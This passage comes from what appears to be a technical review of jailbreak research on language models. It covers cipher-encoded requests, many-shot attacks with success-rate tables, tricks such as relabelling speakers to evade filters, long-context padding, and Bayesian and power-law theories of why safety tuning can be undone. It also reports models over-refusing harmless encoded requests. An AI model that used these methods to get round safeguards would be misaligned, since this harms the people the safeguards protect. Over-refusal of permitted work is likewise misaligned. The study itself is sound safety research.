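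Models that reason before answering soon depended less on familiar ciphers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% to 92%, depending mainly on how predictable the hidden sentence was. For predictable sentences, it did about as well with the rare shift of 12 as with the common shift of 13, but it wrote far more text for the shift of 12. For less predictable sentences, the common shift was still easier.

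These abilities were still patchy in early 2025. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei et al., 2025) gave 18 models three pairs of plain and encrypted text and asked them to decrypt a further message, using nine ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45% exactly right, o1 got 41%, GPT-4o less than 10%, and Llama 3.1 70B less than 1%. Progress since then has been fast. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break ciphers rather than just read them. Claude Mythos 5 broke 85.7% of the tasks in its first tier, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broke 65.3%. Breaking a cipher and holding a conversation in one are different skills, but a model that can do the first can probably read an unusual shift cipher.

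Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, found that newer models could be attacked through ciphers invented for the study, sometimes even when the models decoded only part of the request. A test like *CipherBank* marks a sentence with one wrong letter as a failure, but "How do I bale bread?" is still clearly about baking. In the formula, $D$ should therefore mean that the model has understood the request, and exact-match scores will underestimate it.

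### Whether the answer is any use

A model can decode a request, comply with it and still give a bad answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) proposed a measure for this, which compares a model's accuracy when an attack has succeeded with its accuracy before anyone trained or instructed it to refuse:

$$
\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after a successful jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}
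$$

If a model solves 80% of a set of maths problems before a jailbreak and 60% after it, the jailbreak tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 25%. The calculation leaves out attempts that the model refuses, so that an attack that often fails isn't mistaken for one that makes the model less capable. It also needs questions with checkable answers, which is why the tests included school mathematics.

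Zhu and colleagues measured a similar loss when they tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think at maximum length. The loss from complex ciphers shrank gradually from weaker to stronger models, but most of the loss from role-play and similar prompts disappeared with the next model up from Haiku. In a review of transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), so the weaker models seem to have failed mainly because they couldn't decode the question.

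The figures probably understate how badly an unreadable cipher hurts a weak model. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of phrasing the task for each jailbreak and kept the best score. A model that can't read a four-option question will also guess correctly a quarter of the time, so if it normally scores 75%, total failure shows up as a loss of only two-thirds. The study used these questions in place of harmful requests, so it measured decoding and competence but not refusal.

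The loss was larger on harder questions. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for the problem, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the loss from a cipher would protect more against someone seeking help with a long, difficult project than against someone asking for a single fact, and that protection would shrink as models improve.

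### Refusals without understanding

A model can refuse a request written in cipher without decoding it or recognizing any harm. Zhang and colleagues compared refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and also checked whether the models could decode the text. Mistral 7B refused every request written in a bold mathematical alphabet, harmless or harmful. It couldn't decode any of that text, so its refusals did not depend on what the requests said.

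Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests in an encoding that swaps letters for lookalike characters, even though it could usually decode such text. In ordinary text, it had refused only 10% of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues then kept the prompt that announces an encoding but left the requests in ordinary text, and the model refused 83% of the harmless ones. The announcement evidently caused most of these refusals. SelfCipher had roughly the opposite effect on GPT-4, where talk of a cipher made refusals less likely. Qwen2.5 7B barely reacted to the announcement, so the effect isn't general.

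In the formula, such models have a low $P(C\mid D)$, but for a reason that makes them useless for legitimate encoded text. Judges can also misclassify a response as a refusal when the model merely repeats the encoded text and may not have understood it.

### Does reasoning help a model refuse?

A reasoning model can decode a message in its chain of thought and then judge the plain text, which safety training covers best. In principle, this should keep ciphers from bypassing that training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea, which teaches the model the text of its safety rules and has it practise applying them before it answers. In the published example, o1 receives a request in ROT13 with an instruction not to print the decoded message. It decodes the message in its chain of thought, recognizes that the user is asking how to evade the police,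 and refuses. This shows that the process can work, but we can't tell from one chosen example how often it does.

*Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B decoded 78.4% of the encrypted instructions planted in an agent's materials but acted on only 7.9%, in some cases because it recognized an attack and stopped. Rivasseau turned reasoning off for the invented-cipher attacks because models that could reason first translated the request into English, and the attack then failed to get past their alignment.

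But reasoning also makes a model better at decoding, which can help the attacker. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, found that attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet first succeeded more often and then less often as the encryption got harder. With reasoning, the success rate was lower on the easiest version, but its peak was higher and came at a harder level of encryption. We would expect this from the formula. If the model can already read a cipher without reasoning, reasoning improves decoding little and may help the model notice the harm. When difficulty decoding is what limits the attack, reasoning helps the model decode the request, and the success rate rises unless refusal improves by at least as much. Rivasseau's result needn't conflict with this, since the models in those tests could use the cipher without reasoning.

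Reasoning models may not weigh safety in their chains of thought. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its internal activity at the first token of its thinking. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Once a model had written about a fifth of its thinking, the outcome rarely changed. Turning thinking on changed the usual response to at most 30% of the prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the four mostly became more compliant, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more requests of both kinds.

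Those experiments didn't use ciphers, though, which could matter. A model reads all of a plain request before it starts reasoning, so even an early decision can be based on what the user asked. If the request is in a difficult cipher, the model may not work out its meaning until partway through its reasoning. An early decision would then have to be based on the prompt's appearance, and the model would need to be able to revise it after decoding the message. The o1 example shows a model refusing after decoding a message, but the results of Ri and colleagues suggest that open models seldom change their decision late in their reasoning, at least on plain text.

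## How success grows with the number of examples

When there is no cipher to teach, unsafe demonstrations only encourage the model to comply. Researchers can measure this effect by adding demonstrations a few at a time.

### From one demonstration to twenty

Wei, Wang and colleagues called their version the In-Context Attack. They picked 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, and obtained a harmful answer to each by attacking Vicuna, an open chatbot. They put 1 to 20 of these request-answer pairs before each test request and averaged the results over three runs. They judged the answers with a search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and a model trained to recognize harmful answers, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench in percent.

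| Demonstrations | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 |

The dashes mark prompts that didn't fit in the model's context window. The open models could take in only 4,096 tokens, which left room for 15 demonstrations, or 10 for Llama-2-Chat because of its long system prompt.

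GPT-4 resisted the attack almost completely with up to five demonstrations, but its resistance fell quickly as more were added. It had similarly resisted Yuan and colleagues' three demonstrations when the prompt didn't mention a cipher. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate for GPT-4 rose from 11% with no attack to 65% with 20 demonstrations. The rise may have been smaller there because the demonstrations came from AdvBench and were less like the test requests.

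### Hundreds of demonstrations

Jailbreaking Claude 2.0, Anthropic's leading model in late 2023, took far more examples. Anil and colleagues generated them with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, laid them out as a dialogue between a user and the assistant, added the target question, and sent it all as a single prompt. An attacker needed API access, because ordinary chat websites didn't let users insert invented turns.

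The team used three kinds of test. The first consisted of harmful requests in four categories. The second consisted of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would endorse statements typical of psychopathy and other malevolent traits. The third used innocent questions (one was about Cantonese opera), with insulting answers in the demonstrations. Claude 2.0 also judged the written answers. On 2,000 hand-labelled examples, it correctly distinguished refusals from harmful answers about 98% of the time.

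These are its success rates, in percent, for the harmful requests:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which were almost 70,000 tokens. Results varied widely between tasks, although Anil and colleagues summarize them by saying that five demonstrations fail on Claude 2.0 and 256 work consistently. The success rate for insults passed 50% at about eight demonstrations, while the rate for requests involving violence or hate was still below 40% at 205. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0 and four other models, including GPT-4, gave the demonstrated answer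 almost every time when the prompt contained more than about 128 examples.

Another group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 demonstrations, the ASR on Claude 2.0 was 31%. HarmBench's best reported result for this model, using attacks that need no access to its weights, was 2%.

### A power law for log-probabilities

Success rates are a crude measure while an attack is mostly failing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model found a harmful answer, whether or not it would actually have given one. They found that this changes with the number of demonstrations, $n$, according to a power law:

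$$
-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ demonstrations})\bigr]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K
$$

The left-hand side is the negative log-probability that the model gives a harmful answer prepared in advance, averaged over many requests. Zero would mean the model was certain to give the answer, and larger values mean the answer is less likely.

The constant $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and so how unlikely the harmful answer is at first. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls as demonstrations are added. $K$ is a floor that remains however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If $K$ is zero, the law gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with its intercept set by $C$ and its slope by $\alpha$.

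Suppose developers have trained a model to say "no" when asked whether it likes rye bread, and each demonstration shows an assistant saying "yes" about some other bread. Let $C$ be 8, $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $K$ be 0.

| Demonstrations | Negative log-probability of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the negative log-probability of "yes". Going from one demonstration to four makes "yes" more than 50 times as likely, but 100 such questions would still produce only about two "yes" answers on average. At temperature 0, the model would output "no" until the prompt held more than 130 demonstrations. The log-probability therefore shows the attack's progress long before the ASR does.

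The example also shows why the two parameters should be considered separately. If $C$ fell from 8 to 4, the model would need only 64 demonstrations to reach 61%, down from 256. If $\alpha$ fell from 0.5 to 0.25 and $C$ stayed at 8, it would need 65,536 demonstrations.

The formula doesn't work for zero demonstrations, because $n^{-\alpha}$ becomes infinite at $n=0$. Anil and colleagues found that replacing $n$ with $1+n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another fitted constant, keeps the formula finite at zero and makes it more accurate for small numbers of demonstrations.

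The law is also easier to interpret for yes-or-no questions, where the probability of the harmful answer is close to what an ASR measures. For a written answer, the law describes the probability of one exact text out of a huge number of possible ones, and the negative log-probabilities run into the hundreds. Demonstrations can reduce them by making the model more likely to comply, but also by showing it the style of the prepared answers. A falling curve on written answers is therefore weaker evidence that the model refuses less often, though the success rates in the table above show that refusals did fall.

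### Topics, formats and model size

Varied demonstrations work better than narrow ones. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. In most of the other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, though its success still rose with the number of examples. A narrow set may teach the model to produce only one kind of content, while a varied set may teach it to answer any request.

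Kim, Lee and colleagues' *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that demonstrations on varied topics had no consistent advantage in Llama and Qwen models. They took their demonstrations from public datasets and suggest that freshly written ones, like Anil and colleagues', might behave differently. They also scored every set of demonstrations on the same 50 requests, rather than pairing a narrow set with a topic outside it, so their finding may be compatible with Anil and colleagues'.

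The format of the dialogue affects the intercept but hardly changes the exponent. On the insult task, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". All the curves fell at about the same rate, and the unusual labels seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. The team suggests this is because these formats were less like safety-training dialogues, which would make the effect a mild case of mismatched generalization. The model apparently adapts to unfamiliar labels as it processes the dialogue. When the researchers called the speakers "banana" and "orange", its internal activity at those words came to resemble its activity at the usual labels within the first few exchanges. A filter that looked only for the standard labels would therefore be easy to evade.

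Larger models generally needed fewer demonstrations. Across Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, the exponent grew with size, so the larger models learned faster from the prompt. Size may not speed up learning on every task, though. On two harmless benchmarks, one of common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, results from an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters fit a law in which size affects the starting level and the floor but not the exponent. The same law did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

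### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also tested six question sets unrelated to safety, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense, and found power laws in all of them. This supports the idea that a many-shot attack is ordinary in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern. If so, the attack would be hard to prevent without damaging an ability users want, the model's ability to learn from examples.

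But the same curve can have different causes, as the team showed mathematically using a simplified model. In this model, a component called an attention head collects a summary of each of the $n$ demonstrations and averages them. Averaging more examples reduces the effect of chance, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The same result can also arise because the attention head gives a little of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, and that share shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the prompt gets longer. Both mechanisms produce a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers didn't test whether either occurs in a real language model.

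The comparison was also mismatched, because the harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, while the attacks targeted fine-tuned models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a like-for-like test. The researchers gave a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations of three malevolent personalities. They did the same for two outlooks that training suppresses but that aren't necessarily harmful, such as believing that life has no meaning. Another task swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

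In their account, the model weighs two possibilities, such as whether it is speaking as a normal assistant or as a psychopath. It starts with a prior, the weight it gives to the unusual behaviour before reading any demonstrations. Each demonstration adds evidence, though later ones add less, and the weight after reading them all is the posterior. As demonstrations accumulate, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, climbing steeply around 50%, and then levelling off. A formula based on this account fitted both the harmful and the harmless tasks. Across the five personalities and outlooks, its predictions for data left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

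An S-shaped curve would explain why GPT-4 went from 1% to 46% between five and ten demonstrations. (Wei, Wang and colleagues also have a theorem, based on simplified assumptions, about how many demonstrations are enough.) In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of the behaviour rise as a power of $n$, while in Anil and colleagues' the negative log-probability falls as a power of $n$. Both fit well over the ranges tested, so a good fit can't show which process is at work inside the model. A stronger test would be to disable the components that a many-shot attack depends on and see whether the model also gets worse at learning harmless tasks from examples.

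### Many-shot attacks on newer models

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports results for newer models than Claude 2.0 and the original GPT-4, using prompts with 32 to 256 demonstrations. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B it peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, so adding more did not always help the attack. Two larger models were much more resistant. With 256 demonstrations, the rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. In a separate comparison, it was about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

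The exact numbers of demonstrations are uncertain, because the separate comparison, labelled as using 32, gives the same figures (63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen) that the scaling experiment gives for longer prompts. It is also hard to tell how much of a 10% rate is due to the attack, because the comparison doesn't include requests without demonstrations. In Wei, Wang and colleagues' HarmBench test, GPT-4 scored 11% with no attack.

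Still, the results suggest that basic many-shot attacks had become much less effective against leading commercial models by 2025, while small open models remained vulnerable. Success also no longer rises smoothly towards 100% in every model, at least within the lengths tested. The same study found that as the number of demonstrations grew, the internal representation of a harmful request moved gradually from the region of harmful prompts to the region of harmless ones. In both Llama and Qwen, the move was complete by 16 demonstrations. Qwen still gave harmful answers only 22% of the time at 32 demonstrations, so this shift evidently doesn't guarantee compliance.

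### Harmful examples or a long prompt

Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and length alone might weaken a model's safeguards. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues filled 128,000-token prompts with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful demonstrations. They found that success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of demonstrations. They then replaced these with harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose, or meaningless mock Latin. In the Llama models, these fillers often worked at least as well as the harmful demonstrations.

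The prompts in these experiments also contained an instruction that invited the model to misbehave, so the results show that filler can make an existing jailbreak more effective, but they are weaker evidence of what filler would do alone. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction with harmful demonstrations, the models largely resisted, although success rose somewhat near the maximum length. Success also rose and fell with length, often peaking at only 512 to 1,024 tokens before dropping and then recovering near the limit. A simple weakening of safety in long prompts wouldn't produce that early peak. Before Llama 3.1 8B was instruction-tuned, harmful examples raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones didn't, as one would expect from in-context learning.

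Anil and colleagues' results are hard to explain by prompt length, and the content of the examples clearly mattered in their attacks. Claude 2.0 insulted people who asked about opera because the demonstrations contained insults. Demonstrations limited to discrimination also made the prompt longer, but they didn't get the model to help with deception.

Long prompts affect refusals in newer models, but the direction varies by model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested tool-using AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding and no harmful demonstrations. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far, giving 10% in the abstract and half the starting rate in the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

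A lower refusal rate didn't necessarily make an agent more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it scored zero even on harmless tasks, so it had also lost the ability to do the work. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but this may not reflect caution, since its performance on harmless tasks fell by half. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes an attack that uses long but harmless text on the same subject as the request.

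Length may matter more when the model has to work out what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through long texts, and ended with a neutral question that required the model to combine them. A harmless version would mention flour, yeast and an oven on different pages, then ask what to do with them. The 15 frontier models tested generally refused requests that stated the harmful aim openly, but refused less often when they had to reconstruct it, particularly in longer texts. In tests with harmless fragments, the models could often find and combine the pieces, so an inability to do this doesn't fully explain why they refused less. More reasoning before the answer increased refusals to a limited extent, apparently because the models recognized the harmful aim more often.

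## Why reducing a behaviour's probability does not remove it

A model that refuses nearly every plain request can still comply after 10 or 20 demonstrations. One explanation is that safety training makes harmful behaviour rare without eliminating it, and demonstrations make it common again. Basic probability theory shows why a few demonstrations can undo a very large reduction.

### A mixture of two behaviours

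Wei, Wang and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of a harmful behaviour, $\mathbb{P}_H$, and a safe one, $\mathbb{P}_S$. The model gives any text $s$ the probability

$$
\mathbb{P}(s)=\lambda\,\mathbb{P}_H(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{P}_S(s)
$$

It is as if either a harmful author or a safe author had written the whole text. The prior weight of the harmful behaviour, $\lambda$, is the probability that it was the harmful author. A harmful answer in the text is evidence for the harmful author, and a refusal is evidence for the safe one. Safety training is meant to make $\lambda$ small, but Wei, Wang and colleagues think it is unrealistic for $\lambda$ to be exactly zero, partly because the training text contains toxic material.

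The theorem makes three assumptions. First, both authors are equally likely to write any given request, so only the answers are evidence of which author is writing. Second, what each author writes doesn't depend on earlier questions and answers. Third, each harmful answer in the demonstrations is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable from the harmful author as from the safe one, for some positive $\Delta$.

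Under these assumptions, the evidence from separate demonstrations multiplies. One demonstration favours the harmful author by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$, and $k$ of them by at least $e^{k\Delta}$. This factor grows exponentially while $\lambda$ stays fixed, so enough demonstrations will outweigh any $\lambda$ above zero. To work out how many are enough, Wei, Wang and colleagues score the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. The model's expected score comes within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful author's own score if

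$$
k\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)
$$

Let $\Delta$ be 1 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. If the harmful behaviour has a weight of 0.1, the sum is 0.69 + 2.30 + 2.30, or 5.3, so six demonstrations are enough. If safety training cuts the weight to one in a million, the middle term rises to 13.82 and the sum to 16.8, so 17 are enough. Just 11 more demonstrations are therefore enough to offset making the harmful behaviour 100,000 times rarer.

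Each further tenfold cut in $\lambda$ adds about 2.3 demonstrations to the number needed, because the formula depends on the logarithm of $\lambda$. Lowering $\Delta$ has a larger effect. If $\Delta$ fell from 1 to 0.5, each demonstration would carry half as much evidence on a log scale, and the number needed would double from 17 to 34.

### The same result from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. With two possible behaviours and $n$ demonstrations of one of them, their law implies

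$$
\text{posterior odds}=\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\times\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{Kn}
$$

$\rho_+$ is the prior weight of the demonstrated behaviour and $\rho_-$ that of the alternative. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that each behaviour would produce an answer like those in the demonstrations. The exponent includes $K$, a fitted number that measures how efficiently the model learns from its prompt. Arora and colleagues added it because a demonstration contains many tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others. The quantity $(P_+/P_-)^K$ corresponds to $e^{\Delta}$ in the theorem.

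Suppose the model that developers have trained to deny liking any kind of bread also retains an enthusiastic behaviour. It answers "yes" 80% of the time under the enthusiastic behaviour and 5% of the time under the trained one. The ratio of these probabilities is 16, so if $K$ is 0.5, each "yes" in the demonstrations multiplies the odds of the enthusiastic behaviour by $16^{0.5} = 4$. The chance that the next answer is "yes" is the average of 80% and 5%, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two behaviours.

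| Demonstrations | Enthusiast, prior 1 in 1,000 | Next answer "yes" | Enthusiast, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Next answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.0001% | 5% |
| 5 | 51% | 43% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 80% | 99.9% | 80% |

Making the behaviour 1,000 times rarer moves the curve five demonstrations to the right without changing its shape. Someone who tested the safer model with five demonstrations would see almost no effect and might conclude that the attack had stopped working.

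Changing the other parameters would offer stronger protection. Halving $K$ would double the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds, whatever the prior. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ were equal, no number of demonstrations would change the odds. That could happen in a model that treats the invented answers as text the user typed rather than as a record of how the assistant behaves.

### What preference tuning does to the odds

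In symbols, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)
$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on the known solution to this problem:

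$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}
$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

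The exponential is always positive, so the ideal solution only reweights the answers the reference model could give and never assigns any of them zero probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as another use of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

This lets us compare tuning and demonstrations on the same scale. Suppose every safe answer earns one more unit of reward than every harmful one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Tuning then divides the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that complied 20% of the time now complies about once in 88,000 attempts. But with $\Delta$ at 1, ten demonstrations multiply the odds by $e^{10}$ and bring compliance back to 20%. This assumes that tuning changes only the weights of the two behaviours and leaves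 $\Delta$ unchanged.

Developers could instead aim for zero probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The target is the original model with every answer containing a curse word removed. One way to implement this is to discard unacceptable answers and generate new ones, which requires a reliable test for the forbidden content. Dropping the KL penalty would also push the probability of harmful answers towards zero, but the optimal model would then produce only its highest-scoring answers.

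In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that the penalty for departing from the reference model keeps harmful answers possible. For harmful prompts, they propose measuring that departure from the reference model's answers to the same prompt with a reminder about ethical standards added. In theory, the probability of any answer that the reference model would never give after the reminder then drops to zero. When they modified DPO in this way, the average attack success rate on HarmBench, across plain requests and ten kinds of attack, was 37.0%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary DPO and 44.5% for the SFT model. The change helped but fell far short of removing the behaviour, probably because the reference model still gives harmful answers some probability even after a reminder.

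Standard language models give every possible token some probability, so training is unlikely to reduce a behaviour's probability to exactly zero. How small the probability becomes matters in practice, but the formula is only a rough guide to this because training may not reach the ideal solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance from its starting point.

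### Where the formula doesn't apply

Like the DPO loss, this objective covers only prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, so its solution is not guaranteed to hold for prompts in cipher if the training data contained none.

A hypothetical model originally answers 90% of questions about baking, whether they are in plain English or in a cipher it reads fluently. Developers then train it to refuse such questions, using only plain English and the same reward and $\beta$ as before. Compliance in English falls to about 0.04%. If none of the training carries over to the cipher, compliance there stays at 90%. If half of the change in log-odds carries over, it falls to 5.7%. In that case, five demonstrations with $\Delta = 1$ would restore compliance in the cipher to 90%, compared with ten in English.

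A cipher can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, provided the model can read it. Su and colleagues' theory similarly depends on the assumption that language models give sensible answers to prompts that appear in no training text, such as an ordinary question followed by random symbols. They point out that people can understand such prompts.

Thinking in odds may also explain why SelfCipher's two ingredients worked far better together than separately. Suppose each ingredient multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by its own factor. In English, GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers was 1.0% with the demonstrations alone, 3.0% with the instructions alone and 70.9% with both. These rates are consistent with that assumption if GPT-4 would answer about one plain request in 7,700 unsafely, which would almost always show up as zero in a sample of 199. The results for Chinese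 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo imply starting rates between about one in 4,800 and one in 120, which are also compatible with the zeros observed. This is weak support for the theory because the starting rates are chosen to make the figures agree. The published rates are also shares of requests answered unsafely at temperature 0, so they aren't true probabilities.

Prompts with demonstrations may be rare in $\mathcal{D}$. If they were added, the formula would apply to them, but tuning would still divide the behaviour's odds by a fixed factor, which an attacker could offset with more demonstrations.

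### How well the theory fits real models

Wei, Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so an attack with fewer may still succeed. $\Delta$ is a minimum that has to hold for every harmful request, and most demonstrations could carry much more evidence. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ or $\Delta$ for GPT-4, so the figures of 6 and 17 illustrate the logarithmic scaling and aren't predictions for any particular model.

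The theory predicts that if every demonstration multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, the success rate should follow an S-shaped curve that climbs quickly to its ceiling. GPT-4's success rate rose from 1% with five demonstrations to 46% with ten, so each additional demonstration multiplied the odds by about 2.4 on average. At that pace, the rate would have reached almost 99% with 15 demonstrations. The measured rate was 79%, and five more demonstrations raised it only to 81%.

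The theory could still be correct despite this slowdown. Some requests may be much harder to jailbreak than others, which would flatten the average curve. The measured rate of harmful answers may also level off below 100%, since even a fully compliant model sometimes writes an answer that the judge doesn't count as harmful.

A third possibility is that later demonstrations carry less evidence, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. This would contradict the assumption that each behaviour's answers don't depend on what came before, which is hard to believe of a language model anyway. After 15 harmful answers, even the safe behaviour may well give a high probability to a sixteenth, so the sixteenth is little evidence of which behaviour is producing the text. This wouldn't necessarily make the model safer, because the safe behaviour might then produce harmful answers itself. It could instead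 become less likely to produce them, if the model had been trained to treat a run of harmful answers as a sign of an attack.

Curve fitting hasn't settled whether models follow Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with two versions of Anil and colleagues' power law and with a logistic (S-shaped) curve. On small models they trained on artificial data, all four had typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average probability. The Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the next best. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but say they haven't proved it.

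Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea more directly and rejected it. Suppose a model has read whether each of 50 customers bought rye bread, and must forecast whether the next one will. It could forecast immediately, or it could invent 20 more customers first. A Bayesian forecaster would give the same answer on average either way, because invented customers provide no new information. Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data. The forecasts were stable when the models invented a little data, but drifted when they invented more.

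This result is evidence against using the formulas for exact calculations, particularly with long prompts. It weakens the general argument less, because that argument depends only on demonstrations continuing to shift the odds by a meaningful factor, which can happen even if the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

### Is there always a prompt that works?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, six months before the few-shot theorem. If a model contains a harmful component with any weight above zero, and that component stays distinguishable from the rest, some prompt makes the whole model behave like the harmful component. They concluded that any alignment process that weakens a behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts.

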